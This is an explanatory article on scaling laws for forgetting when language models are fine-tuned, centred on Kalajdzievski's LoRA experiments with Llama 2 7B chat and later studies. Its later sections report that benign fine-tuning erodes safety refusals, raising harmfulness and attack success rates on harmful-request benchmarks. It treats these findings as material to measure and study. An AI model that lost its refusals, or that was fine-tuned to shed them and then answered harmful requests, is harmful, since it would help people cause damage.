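# Scaling laws for forgetting during LLM fine-tuning and what they imply for safety

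## What is forgetting in fine-tuning, and how can it be measured?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a general chat model to their own work. A bank, for example, might train one on its past correspondence with customers. The model improves on the new material but usually gets worse at some of what it could do before. Researchers call this loss forgetting.

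When a company fine-tunes a chat model, the model has normally already had safety training, in which its developer trains it to refuse requests for such things as malware or instructions for fraud. Harmless fine-tuning data, such as a bank's letters, doesn't encourage the model either to keep those refusals or to drop them. In January 2024, Damjan Kalajdzievski, then at the company Tenyx, tried to measure the general problem of forgetting in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat, a safety-trained model from Meta with about seven billion parameters, and measured how far its predictions moved from the original model's.

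### Why new training disturbs old abilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers it computes with) so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. The usual measure of how well the model predicts is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over all positions. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

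Fine-tuning normally lowers the model's loss on the new examples, called the fine-tuning loss. The lower this loss, the more of the new task the model has learned. Each update step changes the trained parameters slightly, based on one batch of examples. But the same parameters also support everything else the model does, from recalling a date to refusing a request, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't penalize damage to those abilities.

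In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums involving the number one, then on sums involving two, and found that it could no longer do the first set. French (1999) recounts the experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, and the effect is still called catastrophic forgetting. It also occurs in large models. Kalajdzievski cites a 2023 experiment by Yun Luo and others in which continued fine-tuning reduced a model's accuracy on the social science part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, from 36.18% to 26.06%. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options.

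### LoRA, or training only a small addition

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's parameters, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that has since become very common. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices beside them. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector into an output vector. For one such matrix W, with a fixed offset b, the LoRA version is

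output = (W + γBA) × input + b

If W maps d1 inputs to d2 outputs, then A has r rows and d1 columns, and B has d2 rows and r columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. Whoever runs the training chooses r, the rank. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the starting model before the first update. The factor γ scales BA when it is added to W.

Each adapted matrix has r(d1 + d2) trained parameters, so doubling the rank r doubles the count. For a square matrix W of width 4,096 and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 trained parameters, compared with nearly 16.8 million in W itself.

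LoRA freezes the original weights W, but this may not prevent forgetting, because the model computes with W + γBA, and a small addition can change the output a good deal. There was still some reason to hope that freezing W would reduce forgetting, since earlier work on neural networks had protected old tasks by isolating the parameters that served them. Kalajdzievski set out to test this.

### What a scaling law is

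A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's loss to quantities such as its size or the amount of training data. The best-known examples come from pre-training. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe the practical appeal: a developer can fit the formula to small, cheap runs and forecast the loss of a very expensive one before paying for it. They start from the widely used Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. With P for the number of parameters and T for the number of training tokens, it reads

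loss = E + A/P^α + B/T^β

A and B here are fitted constants, not the LoRA matrices. No amount of training can bring the loss below E, because the next word of a text is rarely certain. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and it shrinks as P grows. The third is the loss added by having too little data, and it shrinks as T grows.

Each of those terms is a power law, meaning that multiplying P or T by a given factor always multiplies the term by a fixed amount. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as data and training time were not the bottleneck. A constant plus or minus a power-law term, as in the Chinchilla formula, is a shifted power law, and Kalajdzievski's fitted formulas for forgetting are of this type.

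Scaling laws are curves that fit well over the measured range, and researchers still revise their form. In August 2026, *Skaling*, by Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, reported that the Chinchilla formula is off by several percent where model size and data are most out of proportion, because it treats the two as independent. Adding one exponent that links them cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 when extrapolating to larger runs. Using a fitted law for forgetting outside the range of its data requires the same caution.

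Fine-tuning adds a difficulty of its own. To see how the number of parameters matters, one could fine-tune a small model and a large one and compare. But the two would differ in much more than size, since developers pre-train different models on different data and in different ways, and these differences can easily outweigh the parameter count. Kalajdzievski avoided this by keeping one starting model throughout and varying only the LoRA rank, from 8 to 256 in six steps. With adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama 2 7B, that means roughly 20 million trained parameters at the low end and 640 million at the high end. (The paper's appendix prints the larger figure next to rank 8, but the arithmetic only works for rank 256.)

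In the original LoRA recipe, the scaling factor γ is inversely proportional to the rank. This slows learning at high ranks, so a high-rank run might appear to forget little only because it had learned little. To correct for this, Kalajdzievski divided by the square root of the rank instead. The experiments vary the number of parameters trained but keep the model size fixed, so they do not test whether a 70-billion-parameter model forgets more than a 7-billion-parameter one.

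### The forgetting loss

Kalajdzievski's measure of forgetting is a cross-entropy loss with an unusual target. Ordinary cross-entropy compares the model's prediction with the token that really comes next in the text. The forgetting loss replaces that token with the one that the starting model would have predicted. The text comes from the test portion of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which Kalajdzievski chose because it is dense with information and because nearly every large language model has seen this kind of material in pre-training. At each position the starting model supplies its predicted token, and the measurement records the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to that same token:

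forgetting loss = average of −ln(probability that the fine-tuned model gives to the starting model's predicted token)

For example, if the starting model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 after "The capital of Australia is", and fine-tuning lowers that to 0.5, the loss at this position rises from −ln 0.7 = 0.36 to −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The loss is calculated from the probability of the word the starting model predicted, regardless of which word actually comes next in the Wikipedia text.

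The measure is above zero even before training. A model scored against its own predictions has a loss of zero only if it is completely certain of every one. In this example, the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.7, so its loss starts at 0.36. Forgetting should therefore be judged by the rise from this baseline, since a forgetting loss of, say, 1.5 means little on its own.

Kalajdzievski describes the measure as very similar to KL divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Developers often use KL divergence as a penalty to keep a model close to its starting point while they train it on human feedback. But the two can disagree, because the forgetting loss depends on the probability of only one token per position. If fine-tuning raised the probability of "Canberra" from 0.7 to 0.9, the forgetting loss would fall to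 0.11, below its starting value, while KL divergence would rise above zero because the model had changed.

### Why not simply use test scores?

The more familiar way to detect forgetting is to compare a model's benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning. Kalajdzievski gives three reasons not to rely on this. First, a model that did poorly on the benchmark before fine-tuning had little to lose, and two low scores don't show what changed in between. Second, if the new data helps with some questions and hurts on others, the gains and losses cancel out in the score. Third, if the starting model gave the correct answer a low probability, fine-tuning may barely change that probability even as it changes the model's actual predictions.

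Fine-tuning can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its accuracy. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat for 200 update steps on 6,400 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and tested it on the harder questions of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a multiple-choice science test. Accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model chose the same answer as the starting model on just 67.2% of the questions.

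This is good evidence that many answers can change while the score stays steady, but weaker evidence of forgetting. Kalajdzievski treats the 32.8% as questions on which the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, though some could be switches from one wrong answer to another. In the published figures, changes from right to wrong exceed changes from wrong to right by 2.1 percentage points, and the two together cannot exceed 32.8%. So the model went from right to wrong on between 2.1% and about 17.5% of all questions.

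In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compare answers question by question instead of comparing average scores. They count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. They also subtract the changes expected from chance, because two models guessing at random on two-option questions would show 25% "forgetting". By this measure, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting in widely used training pipelines, well below what they had expected from earlier research.

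Researchers have not settled on one measure since. *InstructReplay* (2026) still takes the average drop across five benchmarks, counting any improvement as zero so that a gain in coding cannot offset a loss in mathematics. Gains and losses within a single benchmark still cancel. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) measures forgetting one fact at a time. It tracks the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most likely alternative, and counts a fact as forgotten once the gap drops below zero. This definition is clear, but it requires a list of the facts to protect, whereas the forgetting loss needs only a body of text and a copy of the starting model.

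### What the forgetting loss cannot show

The forgetting loss ignores the correct answer, so it cannot distinguish damage from improvement. If the starting model in the example above had predicted "Sydney" and fine-tuning had taught it "Canberra", the forgetting loss would have gone up. One of Kalajdzievski's two training sets consisted of news articles from September 2023, which the starting model should not have seen, and a model that has learned recent news should predict some things differently. The forgetting loss is therefore best read as a measure of change. When it is measured on encyclopedia text that the starting model already predicted well, most of that change is probably for the worse.

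A model can stop producing something that it still represents internally. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed almost intact and began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training. A model pre-trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly. Harmon and colleagues also note that a lost answer in their own counts may mean that the question no longer draws out knowledge the model still has. This distinction may matter little to a company that has just deployed the model, since its customers see only the output. It matters more for repair, because a suppressed ability should be easier to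 restore than one that is gone.

For safety, the largest gap is that the forgetting loss is computed on WikiText-103, whose Wikipedia articles contain no harmful requests for a model to refuse. The loss therefore doesn't measure refusals. It could rise steeply while the model refused as often as before, or barely change while the refusals disappeared. Researchers could compute the same loss on harmful requests and the starting model's replies to them. Kalajdzievski instead read the models' responses to 50 harmful instructions and found fewer refusals after fine-tuning.

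## What law did Kalajdzievski find, and why does early stopping not escape it?

Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat separately on two datasets. OpenOrca was meant to teach new reasoning skills, and a set of 100 web news articles from September 2023, two months after the model's release, was meant to teach new facts. For each dataset, Kalajdzievski trained an adapter at each of six ranks from 8 to 256. Every run lasted 260 update steps and used 32 new examples of up to 512 tokens per step, for a total of 8,320 examples. Kalajdzievski dropped the first 50 steps as warm-up and compared the fine-tuning loss with the forgetting loss over the rest.

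### Forgetting rises in a straight line with learning

When Kalajdzievski plotted one loss against the other, the points from all six ranks fell close to a single line for each dataset:

OpenOrca: forgetting loss = 2.05 − 1.73 × fine-tuning loss

News: forgetting loss = 3.13 − 1.06 × fine-tuning loss

The minus signs mean that forgetting increases as fine-tuning loss falls. For each 0.1 drop in fine-tuning loss, forgetting loss rises by about 0.17 on OpenOrca and about 0.11 on the news articles. This doesn't show that news causes less forgetting for the same amount of learning, because a 0.1 drop may not represent the same amount of learning on both datasets. The fitted line accounts for 94.5% of the variation in forgetting loss on OpenOrca (R² = 0.945) and 97.4% on news (R² = 0.974).

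The points for adapters of different ranks lie roughly on the same line when forgetting is plotted against fine-tuning loss. A rank-8 adapter has one thirty-second as many trained parameters as a rank-256 adapter. If training fewer parameters protected old knowledge, the rank-8 points would show less forgetting at the same fine-tuning loss. Kalajdzievski concluded that the number of parameters and the number of steps affect forgetting mainly through how much the model learns.

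### The formula in parameters and steps

Kalajdzievski then fitted both losses directly to the number of trained parameters, P, and the number of update steps, N. The form comes from Kaplan and colleagues' law for pre-training, with a constant added:

fine-tuning loss = s + c × [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

forgetting loss = F − m × c × [(a′/P)^α′ + (b′/N)^β′]^ρ

In the first formula, s is the floor that the fine-tuning loss approaches as parameters and steps increase. The bracket measures how far training is from that floor. Its first term shrinks as P grows and its second as N grows. The exponents α and β set how quickly the terms shrink, and a and b set the scales for parameters and steps. The power ρ applies to the sum of the two terms, so the benefit of extra parameters depends on how long training has run. The constant c converts the result into units of loss.

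The second formula has the same shape turned upside down. F is a ceiling, and m is the slope of the straight line without its minus sign. Kalajdzievski fitted a′, b′, α′ and β′ separately, to allow for forgetting that the line alone misses. The published values, with F calculated from them, are:

| Constant | OpenOrca | News |
|---|---|---|
| s, floor of the fine-tuning loss | 0.6126 | 1.9253 |
| c, scale | 0.0020 | 0.0028 |
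| a and a′, parameter scales | 7,000 and 388,000 | 22,000 and 11,000 |
| b and b′, step scales | 72.92 and 23.64 | 54.87 and 97.85 |
| α and α′, parameter exponents | 0.0424 and 0.0351 | 0.0383 and 0.0458 |
| β and β′, step exponents | 0.1219 and 0.1468 | 0.1161 and 0.1044 |
| ρ, joint exponent | 7.6885 | 7.5996 |
| m, slope of the line | 1.7334 | 1.0615 |
| F, ceiling of the forgetting loss | 0.99 | 1.08 |

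The exponents are similar across two very different kinds of text, which Kalajdzievski takes as a sign that the relationship is consistent. The formula fits the fine-tuning loss with an R² above 0.995 on both datasets. For forgetting, the R² is 0.960 on OpenOrca and 0.977 on news. This is only slightly better than the straight line, even though the formula has several more fitted constants.

### Forgetting approaches a ceiling

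Kalajdzievski states in the abstract that forgetting "increases as a shifted power law", but this growth has a limit, F, which is about 0.99 on OpenOrca. The power law describes the gap between the forgetting loss and F, and this gap shrinks as training goes on.

If the fine-tuning loss can never drop below 0.6126, the straight line puts a ceiling on the forgetting loss of 2.0481 − 1.7334 × 0.6126 = 0.986. Kalajdzievski didn't observe forgetting level off at this ceiling. Within the measured range, the formula gives a forgetting loss of at most 0.92, at rank 256 and step 260. At rank 8, even ten times as many steps would bring it only to about 0.95, if the formula held that far.

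The formula also fails at the start of fine-tuning. At rank 8 on OpenOrca, it gives a negative forgetting loss for the first six steps, which is impossible for a cross-entropy. It describes steps 50 to 260, and it can't give the model's forgetting loss before fine-tuning. Kalajdzievski doesn't report that baseline either, so readers can't calculate from the published values what fraction of the total rise a shorter run would avoid.

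### What early stopping buys

The figures below compare short and long runs using the OpenOrca constants. In Kalajdzievski's setup, P is 2,498,560 times the rank. The published values are rounded, so the last digit of each figure may be slightly off.

| Rank | Update step | Fine-tuning loss | Forgetting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 111 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 260 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
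| 256 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 256 | 260 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The rank-8 adapter delays both forgetting and learning compared with the rank-256 adapter. At step 50, its forgetting loss is 0.71, against 0.81 for the larger adapter, but it has also learned less. By about step 111, it matches the larger adapter's fine-tuning loss of 0.71, and its forgetting loss has also reached 0.81.

Early stopping works the same way. Ending the rank-8 run at step 50 instead of step 260 lowers the forgetting loss from 0.87 to 0.71, but it leaves the fine-tuning loss at 0.77 instead of 0.68. A company that is content with 0.77 should stop there, but one that needs 0.68 has to accept the forgetting that comes with it, whether it trains a small adapter for many steps or a large one for fewer.

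Kalajdzievski's claim that forgetting "cannot be avoided through early stopping" applies to a fixed level of learning reached by conventional methods. It covers only training before overfitting, the point at which a model starts to memorize its examples and gets worse on new ones. Kalajdzievski left out the later stage because developers normally stop before it. Stopping a run that has begun to overfit could reduce forgetting without losing useful learning, but the formula doesn't cover that case.

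Early stopping may also preserve the model's old internal representations, which the forgetting loss doesn't measure. In the artificial-grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, the time until the model stopped producing the old rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The time until its internal representations decayed was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the time to the first change and quadruple the time to the second. A run that ends between the two changes keeps most of the old representations.

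### How well the data support the line

All of the fitted points come from twelve runs, six on each dataset, with one starting model and one evaluation text. The R² of 0.95 or more is partly due to how the losses change during training. Within a run, the fine-tuning loss tends to fall and the forgetting loss to rise, and any two quantities that drift steadily will correlate fairly well. Successive points from one run are also not independent tests. The agreement between ranks is better evidence, but it comes from only six runs per dataset, and Kalajdzievski doesn't report repeating any of them with a different random seed.

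Kalajdzievski also describes 8,320 unique news examples drawn from 100 articles, or about 83 per article, but doesn't explain how the articles were divided. If every example filled the 512-token window without overlap, the articles would have to average more than 42,000 tokens, the length of a short book. The examples may have been short fragments or overlapping windows. If they overlapped, part of the fall in fine-tuning loss would come from the model memorizing passages it had already seen.

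Kalajdzievski also doesn't state the learning rate, which later work suggests is a serious omission. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned small models at different learning rates until all reached the same fine-tuning loss. The models trained at lower rates had forgotten less. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, likewise found that similar gains on new tasks came with very different amounts of forgetting. So fine-tuning loss doesn't determine forgetting by itself, and Kalajdzievski's line is probably specific to one training recipe.

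Later work also casts doubt on Kalajdzievski's reasoning that larger models forget more, as Yun Luo and others had reported in 2023, mainly because they achieve a lower fine-tuning loss. Marek and colleagues pre-trained their own models, so they could compare sizes directly. Among models with equal pre-training loss, fine-tuned to the same target, the larger ones forgot less. Marek and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity, since a small model trained on a lot of text has little room for new information without overwriting some of the old.

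### Where the line fails

In the appendix, Kalajdzievski compares the OpenOrca curves with six runs that were not used to fit them, which had larger adapters or different ways of fine-tuning. The results were close to the predictions for adapters of rank 1,000 and 2,500, for full fine-tuning, and for rank-64 adapters on the attention matrices alone. Rank 2,500 trains 6.25 billion parameters and full fine-tuning trains 6.48 billion, and the two learned and forgot very similar amounts. The line therefore held with about ten times as many trained parameters as the largest run used to fit it.

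The other two methods forgot more than the line predicted from their fine-tuning loss. One trained only the model's top three layers, about 607 million parameters, which is close to the number LoRA trains at rank 256. The other, IA3, trained only 1.1 million parameters, which rescale the model's internal activations. Across the additional runs, the R² of the line dropped to 0.185, while the R² of the formula in P and N was still 0.871.

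The formula in P and N doesn't account for how much a model has learned. Its better predictions suggest that these two methods forgot about as much as their parameter counts implied but learned less than LoRA would have. This counts against the hope that training very few parameters protects a model from forgetting. IA3 trains about one-eighteenth as many parameters as LoRA at rank 8, and it still forgot more than the line predicted.

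However, it also weakens the general claim. If two methods can reach the same fine-tuning loss with different amounts of forgetting, then learning alone does not determine how much a model forgets. The deviations Kalajdzievski found all involved more forgetting than the formula predicts, but the formula does not rule out a method that causes less.

### Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

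Four months later, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) published the most direct comparison from the same period, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained the base Llama 2 7B model, which has no chat training, on programming and mathematics. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science.

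Much of what they found fits Kalajdzievski's findings. Models trained with higher ranks learned more and forgot more, and longer training usually increased both. After instruction training on code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.414 on the three tests, compared with 0.509 for LoRA at rank 64. But the rank 64 model had also learned less. At its fourth pass through the data, it solved 41.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a Python programming test, while the fully fine-tuned model eventually solved 49.7%.

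The results at equal learning are harder to fit to a single line. LoRA at rank 256 reached 49.8% on HumanEval, matching full fine-tuning, and forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning had a slight advantage. Biderman and colleagues found a different trade-off on each dataset and drew no general conclusion about which method was better. Their runs do not strictly test Kalajdzievski's formulas, because the team measured benchmark accuracy instead of loss and trained on the instruction data for up to 16 passes, while Kalajdzievski stopped after one.

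*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* used the learning rate that was best for the new task. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, reproduced its pattern when they did the same, but the ranking changed when they considered a range of learning rates. In their experiments on GPT-2, a much smaller model, every LoRA model had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter updates) as pre-training. Full fine-tuning also did better on Llama 2 7B. However, that test used mathematics data, where Biderman and colleagues had already found a slight advantage for full fine-tuning, so it does not overturn their coding result at this size.

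Other comparisons of LoRA and forgetting give mixed results. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but that it can forget more at high learning rates. In a small model that Marek and colleagues trained, LoRA learned less and forgot more. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared six parameter-efficient methods on two newer models of seven and eight billion parameters, and on an image generator. They tuned the learning rate for each method and repeated their runs with three seeds. Methods with similar task scores often forgot different amounts, and LoRA limited forgetting most consistently.

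Together, these results support a modest version of Kalajdzievski's law. Within one method and training recipe, more learning generally brings more forgetting. Changing the rank mostly moves the model along the curve relating the two, but changing the method or the learning rate can change how much the model forgets for a given amount of learning.

### From the average to a single fact

Even an accurate law of this kind predicts only an average over the tokens of WikiText-103, so two models with the same forgetting loss may have forgotten different things. A company usually wants to know whether its model will still answer certain questions correctly, which is much harder to predict.

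Su and Zhang tried to do so with measurements of the training run itself. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with rank-8 LoRA and tracked 64 protected facts in each. For every fact, they measured how small nudges to the parameters changed the model's preference for the correct answer, then used these measurements to predict the effect of new nudges. In the main validation runs, the correlation between predicted and measured changes ranged from 0.974 to 0.998.

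Su and Zhang also used these measurements to make five predictions about what a run would forget. They wrote down the predictions and a criterion for success before testing them on new data, and all five failed. In one case, a statistic had ranked the facts by prediction error with a correlation of 0.639, but the correlation was only 0.075 on a new set. They attribute the failures to forgetting requiring larger parameter changes than those at which they had checked the measurements. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a change about 18 times larger than the largest one they had checked.

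Su and Zhang had more success with a less ambitious goal, an upper limit on the probability that a run would make the model forget a given fact. The cautious version of this limit held in all 112 test conditions. The method certified a fact as safe if its limit was below 5%, and every certified fact survived every test run. But it certified only 24% of the eligible facts, and most of the others also survived. The method also needs many extra training runs, and they tested it only on short runs of 40 or 80 steps with a simple optimizer.

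## Does safety behavior erode according to the same law?

Kalajdzievski's formulas describe changes in a model's predictions on Wikipedia text. To check whether fine-tuning also reduced refusals, Kalajdzievski gave the models 50 random requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and read the responses by hand. The test covered only the rank-8 models, which had forgotten the least. Llama 2 7B chat refused 32 of the 50 requests before fine-tuning. The model trained on news articles refused 24, and the model trained on OpenOrca refused 16. Neither refused a request that the original model had answered, so the news model had lost 25% of the original refusals and the OpenOrca model 50%.

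These percentages are rough because there were only 32 refusals to lose. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 13% to 42% for news and from 34% to 66% for OpenOrca. Kalajdzievski doesn't report how many of the same refusals both models lost. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time if the OpenOrca model lost the same eight as the news model plus eight more, but about 15% of the time if the two models lost entirely different refusals.

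The starting count of 32 is also low for a safety-trained model. In the examples Kalajdzievski prints, the prompt includes the opening words of a compliant answer, which probably pushed all three models toward complying.

Kalajdzievski's test shows that refusals fell during ordinary fine-tuning, but it can't show that they followed the same formula. The paper doesn't fit a curve to the refusals. That would take counts at many steps and ranks, and the test gives one count per dataset.

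### More forgetting, fewer lost refusals

The two datasets give a reason to doubt that safety behavior eroded according to the same law as general forgetting. At step 260, the fitted formulas put the rank-8 forgetting loss at about 0.97 for news and 0.87 for OpenOrca. Both runs share a baseline, so the news model had moved further from it. The news model also became substantially worse at the ARC science questions, while the OpenOrca model's accuracy changed much less. Yet the OpenOrca model lost twice as many refusals, so using general forgetting to guess which model was less safe would have given the wrong answer.

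Kalajdzievski's explanation is that OpenOrca's answers carry out the instructions they are given, so training on them makes a model more likely to carry out harmful instructions too. The news articles don't train this behavior. The explanation is plausible, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, and Kalajdzievski didn't test it separately.

A more controlled comparison also found that the data matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on several datasets with the same harmless answers, number of examples and number of update steps. Only the wording of the requests differed, yet some of the resulting models were clearly more harmful than others. Training on the unaltered examples left the average harmfulness score at 1.00, compared with 1.01 before fine-tuning. A formula that uses only the numbers of trained parameters and update steps would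 predict the same result for all these runs.

### Benign data and harmful answers

A few months before Kalajdzievski's paper, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of the same problem in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. They trained each model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on public datasets meant to make models more useful: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images.

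| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Harmfulness rose in all five cases. After benign fine-tuning, requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more likely to succeed than those in other categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these four categories less well. Training on deliberately harmful data raised harmfulness far more than training on any of the benign datasets.

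Training for more epochs on Alpaca did not reliably make the models more harmful. This doesn't fit a simple law in which models keep losing safety as the number of steps rises. Qi and colleagues think the models began to overfit and became worse at answering in general, including at giving harmful answers. Kalajdzievski's formula excludes overfitting, so the result doesn't refute the formula. The result also shows a weakness of the harmfulness rate, which can fall because a model has become less capable, even if the model refuses no more often.

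Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage. The model may forget its safety training, as it forgets other things. Or being helpful may conflict with being harmless, so that training for one weakens the other. If forgetting were the only cause, the data that changed the model most should also weaken its refusals most. Kalajdzievski's OpenOrca result fits the conflict explanation better. But the news model also lost eight refusals without any training in following instructions, so forgetting probably contributes.

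Safety training may also be easier to lose than other training. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on a safety task and a reasoning or knowledge task, one after the other, in both orders. In all nine pairings, the safety task lost more performance when trained first than the other task did. However, the safety tasks concerned toxic language and social bias and did not measure refusals.

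### Safety and general ability side by side

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured safety and general ability in the same models, which allows a more direct comparison. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They measured harm by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an answer a judge model classifies as unsafe. One of their measures of general ability was MMLU, on which guessing scores 25%.

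| Fine-tuning | Examples | Attack success rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full | 100 | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full | 5,000 | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA | 100 | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA | 5,000 | 44.8% | 65.3% |

With full fine-tuning, almost all of the safety loss came within the first 100 examples. Going from 100 to 5,000 examples reduced MMLU accuracy nearly to chance, but attack success stayed about the same. With LoRA, attack success rose by more than 42 percentage points between 100 and 5,000 examples, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 3 points. Someone using MMLU accuracy to estimate the additional safety loss would have greatly overestimated it with full fine-tuning and missed most of it with LoRA.

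Guo and colleagues trained for five epochs in batches of 20, so their run on 100 examples took only 25 update steps. The models and training recipes differ, but if refusals can collapse this early, a curve fitted from step 50 onward, like Kalajdzievski's, could miss the collapse entirely.

A harsh training recipe may have caused some of the collapse in MMLU, and the changes in Qwen 2.5 7B were smaller. Still, other work also suggests that one general measure can miss important changes. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on legal and medical data and tracked many of their abilities and habits. One 80-billion-parameter model kept its scores on factual knowledge and instruction following after legal training, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues more narrowly that generic forgetting alone does not adequately explain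 the loss of safety. Its experiments used deliberately harmful data, so they are less informative about benign fine-tuning.

The link appears closer within a single dataset. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, gave five models safety training and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varying the learning rate, the number of epochs and whether they used LoRA. The further a model's predictions moved from those of its starting model, measured by KL divergence, the lower it scored on both safety and helpfulness. Scores fell less for larger models.

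Together with Kalajdzievski's results, this suggests that safety loss may follow a fairly regular curve that differs for each kind of data. If so, a company could use general forgetting to compare two runs on the same data, but not to decide which of two datasets is safer.

### A proposed fourth-power law

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) proposed a law for how safety erodes during fine-tuning. They define safety loss as the drop in the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers on safety-related prompts. If the starting model already answers these prompts ideally, as they assume, safety loss equals the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned model on those prompts. This makes it similar to Kalajdzievski's forgetting loss, but measured on safety-related text.

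The argument starts from the idea that only a few directions of change in the parameters matter much for safety. Springer and colleagues call these directions alignment-sensitive. If fine-tuning moves the parameters a small distance d along them, the cost is at least roughly

safety loss = ½ × λ × d²

where λ measures how sharply safety falls in the sensitive directions.

Springer and colleagues then suppose that a harmless new task initially pulls the parameters almost at right angles to the sensitive directions. If training continued in a straight line, safety would survive. But the pull changes as the parameters move. After a short training time t, which is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the parameters have changed by

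−t × g + ½ × t² × Hg + terms of order t³

Here g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, so training initially moves along −g. H is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, and Hg describes how the path bends. The first term barely moves the parameters in the sensitive directions, because g is almost at right angles to them. If the path bends partly towards those directions, the distance moved along them grows as t². Safety loss depends on the square of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply this lower bound by 16.

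If the new task moves the weights along the sensitive directions from the start, the distance grows in proportion to t and safety loss grows as t². Springer and colleagues treat this as the simpler case, in which the task directly changes safety behavior. Data that trains compliance might be an example, but they did not test that.

A fourth-power curve starts slowly and accelerates, whereas Kalajdzievski's curve flattens as it approaches a ceiling. The two don't contradict each other, because Springer and colleagues describe answers to safety prompts at the very start of training, while Kalajdzievski describes predictions on Wikipedia between steps 50 and 260. The erosion of safety behavior could accelerate at first and flatten later.

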